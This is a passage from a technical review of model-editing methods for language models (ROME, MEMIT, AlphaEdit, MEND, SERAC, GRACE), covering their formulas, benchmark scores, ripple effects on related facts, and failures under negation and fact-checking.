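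With thousands of dimensions there may be directions that hardly any known fact uses, and an editor can confine its changes to those. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with a null-space projection. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and compute $K_0K_0^{\top}$, whose eigenvalues show how heavily the keys use each direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of $\hat U$, and build the projection

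$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Multiplying an update by $P$ removes every part that would change the output for the protected keys. In the example, $(0.8, 0.6)$ is the only protected key and $P$ keeps the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$. The projection does not depend on the edit, so a developer computes it once and reuses it.

The protection is only approximate in practice, although the equation is exact. The 100,000 keys far outnumber the dimensions of the space, so every direction may be used by at least one key. Fang and colleagues therefore treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The protection also covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

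AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so its update does not grow by the full factor of 5/3. For a single edit, it makes a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the correction, where $s$ is the squared length of the part of the edited key that survives the projection. In the example $s$ is 0.36, so the output for the edited key moves only 26% of the way to its new value. The fraction would be higher for a key with a longer surviving part.

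### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to batches of thousands with MEMIT. Within one layer, MEMIT stacks the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the missing parts of their values in a matrix $R$, and computes

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of existing keys multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal of preserving old associations while adding new ones. The difference is that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new associations and so accepts some error on both.

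The table shows each formula applied to the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ also set to the identity. The size of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Update | Output for the edited key $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0.8,0.6)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
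| Exact edit with $(0.8,0.6)$ held fixed | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.33, −0.33) | 2.36 |
| AlphaEdit | (0.74, 0.26) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.62 |

None of these updates makes the full correction without affecting at least one of the other two keys. No update could do so in two dimensions, because the keys $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0,1)$ span the whole plane and holding both fixed would rule out any change.

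MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, based on causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the target vector that should be in the residual stream after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, recomputing the activations after each edit because changing one matrix alters the inputs to later layers. Layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each layer contributes exactly its intended share, all six contribute equally.

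After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on reliability, 88.6% on generality and 73.7% on locality. ROME, applied one fact after another, scored about 50% on all three. These scores are based only on which of two answers is more probable, so random guessing would score 50%. With small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it enforces each new association exactly, as Meng and colleagues suggest.

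Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT by making 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% reliability and MEMIT 65.7%. Locality was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. The projection clearly helped, but considerable damage remained. MEMIT's weakness also depended on the model, since its reliability on GPT-J was 98.6% in the same test.

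### Fine-tuning one layer

Another option is to run plain gradient descent on one layer. A constrained version limits how far each weight can move. Meng and colleagues compared both versions with ROME and MEND by making single edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
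| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, trained on general text | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every editing method produced the requested answer almost every time, but only ROME combined high generality with high locality. Constraining fine-tuning protected other facts, but the edits carried over less often to reworded prompts. ROME's generality is far higher here than the 46.7% in the previous section, probably because these figures again count an edit as successful when the new answer is merely more probable than the old one.

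Fifteen volunteers also read text from the edited models. They judged ROME's output consistent with the new fact more often than output from constrained fine-tuning, but they found ROME's output somewhat less fluent.

These baselines train on one sentence, so their results provide little evidence about fine-tuning on larger collections of text, including synthetic documents that present the new fact as true.

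### Learned editors

ROME computes its update from a formula, whereas MEND trains a small network to produce one. The network starts from the gradient, the change that ordinary fine-tuning would make to a matrix. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to process. But for a single token, the gradient is always a column multiplied by a row. The row is the input that the layer received, and the column shows how the layer's output should have differed. Mitchell and colleagues feed only these 20,000 numbers to the network, which returns an altered column and row that are multiplied to give the edit.

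Before training, the editing network returns its input unchanged, so MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning. Training then rewards the network when the edited model answers a reworded question correctly and penalises it when the model's predictions on an unrelated input shift. The network therefore learns from examples which predictions to leave unchanged, which carries a risk. In the table, training MEND on CounterFact raised its generality to 97.0%, but it also made the edited models give the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject.

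### External memories

Other editors leave the original weights alone and decide, for each input, whether a stored correction applies. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such editor, SERAC, which stores edits as text in a memory. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, separately trained model answers the question using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

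SERAC's edits are text, so they can describe an attitude as well as a fact. After the edit "Topic: bananas, sentiment: negative", a small chatbot that had praised bananas called them too sweet. SERAC needs no access to the original model's weights, and the same trained editor can work with several models. But the second model produces the corrected answers, so their quality depends on it.

GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), attaches a table to one layer inside the network. Each entry has a key, a replacement output for the layer, and a radius. The key is the activation recorded when the model made a mistake. If a new activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored output; otherwise, the layer runs normally.

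GRACE updates its table as edits arrive. If a new mistake lies close to an existing key and needs the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If it needs a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. A larger radius covers more rewordings but also catches more unrelated questions. Sutton and colleagues control the same trade-off with the threshold in their stealth edits.

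How well GRACE can cover several edits with one key depends on how much the corrections overlap. For 1,000 edits to a question-answering model with 60 million weights, it needed only 137 keys. For 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL, made with corrected sentences from biographies that GPT-3 had written, it needed 1,341 keys, nearly one per edit.

With both methods, the developer can easily withdraw an edit by deleting its entry. Anyone with a copy of the model can do the same. The original answer then returns, because the weights that produced it never changed.

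### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Causal tracing seems to justify ROME's choice of layer, at least on average across many facts. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and found that edits generalised best in the middle, roughly where tracing had shown the strongest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the match also holds for individual facts. If a model stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing each in its own layer should work best.

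They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one. Many appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

The rewrite score is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain and 0 if it changes nothing. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

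The researchers then found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within each layer for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more persuasive. They added MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased a fact, strengthened it, restored the answer the model gave under noise, and trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points,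 even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

The last task, fact forcing, showed the strongest link. It is also the most similar to causal tracing, and it has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a separate question from where an edit will be effective. They suggest that the two can differ because an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

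Editing practice is largely consistent with this. *EngramEdit* (2026) notes that locate-then-edit methods may use tracing only to motivate a fixed choice of layer. In that case, the "locate" step picks a default layer for the model rather than searching for each fact.

### What the result means for interpretability

Many researchers hope that interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, will make edits more precise. Hase and colleagues' result counts against the simplest version of this hope, in which a developer finds where the model stores a fact and changes it there. The result covers only one kind of localization, short factual statements, and models of up to six billion weights, and the researchers think interpretability will probably help editing at some point.

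Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact. An MLP block has many more neurons than outputs. In the small GPT-2 model they studied, the output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Activity in those dimensions can still differ between subjects.

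A rank-one edit needs only some sign of the subject in a layer's activity. It can use that sign to detect the subject and then write the new answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in the neuron activity that switched the model from one fact to another in this way. When they removed the part of each direction that could not normally affect the output, the switch stopped working. They also showed that ROME edits in many middle layers are approximately equivalent to interventions of this kind.

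A successful edit is poor evidence that the editor has found and replaced the original knowledge. This may not matter for correcting a date of birth, as long as the model gives the right date. It matters more for removing dangerous knowledge, because the original may still be in the weights, and another prompt or a little more training could bring it back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether a better way of locating facts would help with this problem. They confirmed Hase and colleagues' doubts about causal tracing, since edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model. They then searched for the layers where the model retrieves a fact, rather than those that turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers'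 accuracy rose quickly. In three models with seven to nine billion weights, they fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes.

All the editing methods were trained on the same type of sentence, so the revealing test used a different format. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited any other way. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Classifiers could also still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

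This is the best evidence here that interpretability can make an edit deeper and more durable, qualities the rewrite score does not measure. However, finding the lookup layers took manual analysis, and the retraining comparison was informative for only one of the tasks. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, retraining on half of them naturally restored the original answer for the rest, and most of the approaches performed about equally well.

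Newer work suggests that the usefulness of localization varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

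*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a similar split when correcting the behaviour of AI agents. Confining the correction to the layers identified by causal analysis helped in one model and hurt in another. In a 26-layer Gemma model, a correction spread over 8 to 12 layers taught the agent never to ask the user for clarification. The correction had to cover 18 layers before the agent learned to act when a request had one possible meaning and ask when it had several. The researchers had written down rules for predicting when confinement would work, but the original rule and its revision gave different predictions for another model, Phi-4, and both were wrong. For now, developers have to find out which layers to edit by trying the edit in several of them and measuring the results.

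## When a fact is changed, do its consequences change too?

The reliability and locality scores that developers use to compare layers don't measure whether facts that depend on the edited fact change with it. If a developer edits a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, the league he plays in, his club's home city and probably the country he lives in should change too, but his mother, date of birth and nationality should not. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these implied changes ripple effects and define an edit's severity as the number of facts it affects. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it would also change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in the city.

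### The RippleEdits benchmark

To test for these changes, Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. RippleEdits has 2,000 edits that insert recent, true facts, 1,000 that insert false facts about random subjects, and 1,000 that insert false facts about well-known subjects. After each edit, the model answers questions based on six criteria. The table applies these criteria to an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

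| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, because the relation runs both ways |
| Composition I | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Composition II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" |
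| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still name the same woman as Prince's mother |

The first four criteria test propagation, and the last two test locality close to the edit. The evaluation counts only edits that worked and only questions that rest on facts the model already knew. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% in 2023. They handled aliases well, but their logical generalization scores varied widely. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for well-known ones, whose facts have more connections to update.

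Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this much simpler method beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points.

### MQuAKE's chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) uses questions that link two, three or four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should no longer be Carrie Johnson. Some questions depend on several edits. In one, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in Beijing, not in Emeryville, where Pixar is based.

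Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. The researchers then used MEMIT to make the edits for one question at a time. The edited model could recall every individual fact in 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly, even though it needed to get just one of three wordings right. ROME scored 7.4%. With step-by-step prompting, ROME's score rose to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%.

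In September 2024 the team corrected the 3,000-question subset behind these figures because some edits conflicted with others. These conflicts matter mainly when an editor inserts the edits for many questions together, so they are unlikely to explain scores this low.

### Recent scores

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) ran RippleEdits on 100 single edits of well-known subjects. Their own editor, also called SUIT, builds on AlphaEdit and confines each edit to directions specific to the subject and the new answer.

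| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Composition I | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Composition II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AlphaEdit scored 0.21 on logical generalization, about the same as ROME's 22.0% on well-known subjects with LLaMA in 2023. The models may differ, but there is little sign of progress. The perfect preservation scores mean less than they seem to, because RippleEdits averages half a preservation question per edit of a well-known subject. A hundred edits would yield about 50 questions, and giving any one of the subject's other correct answers is enough to pass. Relation specificity has far more questions, and AlphaEdit failed about 40% of them. Editing one fact about a famous person therefore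 often damaged other facts about the same person while failing to update those that should have changed.

The MEMIT row warrants some caution because *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured 75.7% for MEMIT on aliases with Llama 3 8B, compared with 13% here. But the two papers' results on logical generalization are nearly the same, at 18.6% and 19%.

### Why edited facts stay isolated

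This is partly because locate-then-edit methods work in one direction, from the subject, so editing a fact about Prince's siblings does not change the model's output for "Carminowe".

The zeros on Composition II probably have a related cause. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the model has to work out who the founder is before it can use the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in GPT-J with two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall its country. If ROME edits layer 5 to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, but the model identifies the building only in a later layer, it cannot use the edit because layer 5 has already run. The paper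 calls this "hopping too late".

The table shows accuracy on two-step questions when the edited fact comes first or second in the chain, along with locality on CounterFact.

| Layers edited | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Edits to early layers work better for the first step and edits to late layers for the second, as the explanation predicts. Edits to late layers also often fail when the question is reworded. He and colleagues therefore inserted the same fact in six layers. Average two-step accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but locality collapsed and the edited model's text became highly repetitive.

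The same account explains why written reasoning helps. Once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name is in the text, and the edited layer can respond to it. As an alternative to editing the weights, Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external memory, has the model split the question into steps, and checks each provisional answer against the memory. MeLLo beat the weight editors by a large margin, but it leaves the old facts in the weights.

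### Predicting which facts will move

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that an edit's effects on other facts come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. If so, a developer could estimate before an edit which facts it will disturb.

One predictor, GradSim, compares the gradients that fine-tuning would use to strengthen each of two facts. When the gradients point in similar directions, an update that strengthens one fact should affect the other too. Storing the gradients can take a lot of memory, because each has one value for every weight it covers.

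CLaRE, which Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, uses activations instead. It runs each fact's prompt as far as the last of the layers that causal tracing picks out and records the vector $h$ at the last token of the subject's name. The entanglement of facts $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{\langle h_i, h_j\rangle}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

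The researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other fact shifted. Across five editing methods, CLaRE's score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast.

These correlations are high partly because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts. Randomly chosen pairs could give weaker correlations, since most of them might hardly shift. CLaRE also predicts how much an answer will change, regardless of whether it should. If two prompts begin with "Prince", the vector at that word is identical whatever comes next, so the score can't distinguish a question about his siblings from one about his mother. The score is more useful for choosing which facts to protect or retest after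 an edit than for deciding which ones should change.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined both the changes that should follow from an edit and those that should not. With five editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Propagation tended to be better when the keys of the edited fact and its consequences were moderately similar, but very high similarity could hinder it when the facts needed different new answers. Facts that should have stayed the same tended to suffer more damage when their keys were similar to the edited fact's. These are correlations from naturally occurring facts, but they suggest why it is hard to improve propagation without harming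 locality.

### Editing the consequences as well

If a model doesn't carry an edit through to its consequences, a developer can work out the consequences and edit those too. ChainEdit automates this. It searches Wikidata for patterns such as "a child's mother is the father's spouse", prompts the language model to judge whether each pattern generally holds, and keeps those that pass. When a request changes Alice's father, ChainEdit queries the model for the new father's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it changes Alice's father and makes Mary her mother in one batch of edits.

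On Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. Reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. A modified version, MEMIT-Merge, avoided most of that loss, with 98.2% reliability and 61.5% logical generalization. Composition improved much less with MEMIT, from 34.3% to 37.4%. Dong and colleagues looked for rules specifically for the relations in RippleEdits, so the gains might be smaller for facts outside the benchmark.

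Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), from Huang and colleagues, builds a similar list of consequences and adds a list of nearby facts to preserve. It then chooses the new value vectors $v_i$ for the edit and its consequences together, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term favours vectors that produce the requested answers $o_i^*$. The second penalises large changes, especially when $d_i$ is high, meaning the fact's key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, because a single matrix would need a large update to produce them. Before changing the weights, JNO checks whether the chosen vectors would produce the right answers and rejects the edit if too many would fail.

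On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. It also scored higher on composition (58.2% against 49.3%) and relation specificity (72.4% against 58.7%). Its reliability was lower, at 96.2% instead of 99.2%, mostly because it rejected 3.7% of edit requests. When JNO was required to make every edit, its logical generalization score fell to 66.4%.

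The rival editors in this test also received the consequences as facts to edit. AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalization here, far above its 0.21 in the test by Park and colleagues. The set-ups differ in other ways, but most of the improvement probably comes from listing the consequences, and a smaller amount from joint optimization. With both ChainEdit and JNO, the model is likely to keep giving the old answer for any consequence that nobody lists.

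### When it is unclear what should follow

Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) connect this problem to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have not agreed on a general solution, and Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits the problem.

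An edit can leave open which other facts should change. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places. If the moon is made of cheese, nobody could list all the consequences. What follows from an edit also depends on background beliefs, and a bare statement such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or explanation to help a reader interpret it.

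RippleEdits has this problem even in its own example, where an edit makes Carminowe the sibling of Prince. Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same. But under one of the benchmark's rules, a person has the same mother as their sibling, which would give Prince Carminowe's mother. Giving Carminowe Prince's mother would be just as consistent. Dong and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with fathers, and their rules can represent both outcomes so that a user can choose. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 test questions by hand and found all of them sound, but they checked whether each question and answer made sense together, not whether the answer had to follow from the edit.

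Some apparent failures may be reasonable responses, because the benchmark scores declining to answer as an error, even though it could be right when an edit leaves several possibilities open. In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits, the model gave an answer such as "unknown" to 45%, kept its old answer for 20.5%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text for 34.5%. This scoring may also be why GPT-3, with the new fact in its prompt, did worse than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization. GPT-3 declined to answer 49 of 100 such questions, compared with 28 for LLaMA.

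However, the objection does not explain most of the gap between editing methods. If the questions had no definite answers, putting the fact in the prompt should not help much, but it did. On edits to well-known subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with the fact in its prompt and 22.0% after a ROME edit. On relation specificity, it scored 78.0% and 20.6%. The words "Imagine that" in the prompt supply some of the missing context, but the model evidently could work out many of the expected answers. MEMIT also scored only 21.8% on logical generalization in GPT-2 XL when the edits were true, recent facts from Wikidata.

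Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right answer is defined exactly. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about an artificial world where some facts make others more likely. A person's university, for example, affects their probable occupation. A separate statistical model, which follows Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, calculates what the language model should conclude after an edit. For an occupation $o_d$ and a person $s$, it averages over each university $o_u$ the person might have attended:

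$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose there are only two universities, the training text places a woman at the old one ten times, and the edit counts as 1,000 observations of her at the new one. The statistical model starts every count at one, so the probability that she attended the new university is 1,001/1,012, or about 99%. If 60% of the new university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of the old university's, the probability that she is a politician becomes about 59%.

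When an edit should have changed a second answer in this way, the language model gave the requested answer every time but the correct second answer only 1% of the time. An ambiguous question cannot explain this failure. The standard is debatable in another way, though, because it infers the woman's occupation entirely from her university and gives no special weight to sentences about her own job. This is correct in the artificial world, but a reader of real biographies who learned that a film producer had gone to a different university would still believe she was a producer. The model was also tiny, and the researchers tested only one editor, a form of LoRA.

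Editing methods still do badly on consequences that follow logically from the changed fact, and these give firmer evidence than consequences that are only probable. Many practical corrections have such logical consequences. If OpenAI corrected Max Schrems's date of birth, a tester could check the model's answer for his age by arithmetic, without settling any question about possible worlds.

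## Does the model take in the new fact or only repeat it?

A tester can also ask about the edited fact itself in a different form. A model that has taken in the claim that an actress's mother tongue is English should not complete "Her mother tongue is not" with "English", and should judge the full statement true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, ran both checks on nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They edited two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. They counted an answer only if it matched the edit's target exactly.

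### Adding the word "not"

One of the edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The editor inserts either "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not English". The tester then asks the model to continue the sentence after "is" or "is not". The target, "English", is right when the edit and the query match, and wrong when only one of them contains "not". The table shows how often Llama produced the target after MEMIT edits.

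| Dataset | Normal edit, normal query (should be high) | Normal edit, negated query (should be low) | Negated edit, negated query (should be high) | Negated edit, normal query (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

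The other eight methods did about as badly. On Multi-CounterFact, their scores for negated queries ranged from 66.9% to 76.7%. The last column shows the strangest result. After an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue was not English, the model usually said it was English.

On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the target after fewer than 9% of the negated queries with every method, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Reliability was also lower on this dataset, but a drop from 98.2% to 77.5% is far too small to explain the fall in that rate from 69.4% to 6.2%.

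Word order may explain part of the problem. These editors act at the last token of the subject's name, which comes before "not" in the Darrieux sentence. The models process text from left to right, so the vector at that token is the same with or without "not", and only the computation from "not" onward can make the answers differ.

Liu and colleagues give no figures for the unedited models, so it is unclear how well that computation works for facts the model learned normally. An unedited Llama might wrongly complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", or correctly complete it with "English". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models misjudged negated text before any edit, and that inserting negated facts with AlphaEdit did not solve the problem. Some of the 69.4% is therefore probably due to a weakness the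 models already had.

### Judging the same statement true or false

The fact-checking test avoids negation. The model reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and must answer "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. The table compares how often the model produced the target after a MEMIT edit and how often it called the matching statement true.

| Dataset | Llama gives the target | Llama judges it true | Qwen gives the target | Qwen judges it true |
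|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 64.6% | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 95.4% | 64.4% | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 32.8% | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 60.9% | 58.0% | 13.6% |

The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after. Suppose an unedited model accepts 20 of 100 statements, and the edited model accepts the same 20 and 30 others. The edited model accepts half of the statements, but its reported accuracy is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

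But this can't account for most of the difference. If Qwen's true rate were 93.4% instead of 37.3%, the unedited model would already have accepted nearly nine in ten of the statements, almost all of which are false. The fact-checking result is therefore the stronger of the two. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen would usually give English as Darrieux's mother tongue, but would often answer that this was false when asked directly.

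### Are edits like adversarial attacks?

Liu and colleagues explain both failures by comparing edits to adversarial attacks. In a well-known attack on image classifiers, a little noise, meaningless to a human viewer, makes the program label a panda as a gibbon. The attacker searches for the smallest change to the image that produces the chosen label. An editor similarly searches for a small change to the weights that produces the chosen answer, and its objective includes no examples of when to withhold that answer. The search may therefore settle on a shortcut that produces the answer without changing the model's knowledge of the subject. On this view, editing fails because of the same precision that makes it attractive, so better versions of the same methods would not help.

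The premise about the objective is largely right, but the data don't fully support the conclusion. The problem is less clear in Wiki-Counterfact than in the other datasets, which should not happen if it were inherent in this kind of editing. Edits also generalize in ways that adversarial noise does not. They hold for most rewordings, and after a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with a vaccine.

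Models can also ignore a "not" in their training material when they are trained by methods other than precise editing. In *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, researchers trained models on documents that presented a false claim and warned that it was false. The models came to treat the claim as true, even when the documents repeated the warning many times. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. With specific corrections, such as naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, the belief rate still averaged 39.9% across six claims.

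Liu and colleagues' paper has a narrower hypothesis that fits the results better, which is that the edit ties the name to the answer and the words in between contribute little. This would explain why "not" makes so little difference, but it leaves open whether the fault can be repaired. Researchers could include negated and true-or-false prompts in the editing method's objective. If the failures then disappeared on prompts the method had not used, they would come from how researchers set up the edits, not from precise editing itself.

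### The old fact underneath

If an edit only ties a name to a new answer, the old answer may still be in the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found signs of this when classifiers could still recover athletes' original sports from the model after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* gives more direct evidence because its masks restore old answers even after edits they were not trained on.

Each mask switches off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited matrix, depending on the model and editor. A mask trained on facts about other people can't contain the information that Marie Curie discovered radium, so that information must have survived the edit. This is less surprising because ROME adds its update to the old matrix, so a mask that removes the entries where the update matters most can leave much of the original intact.

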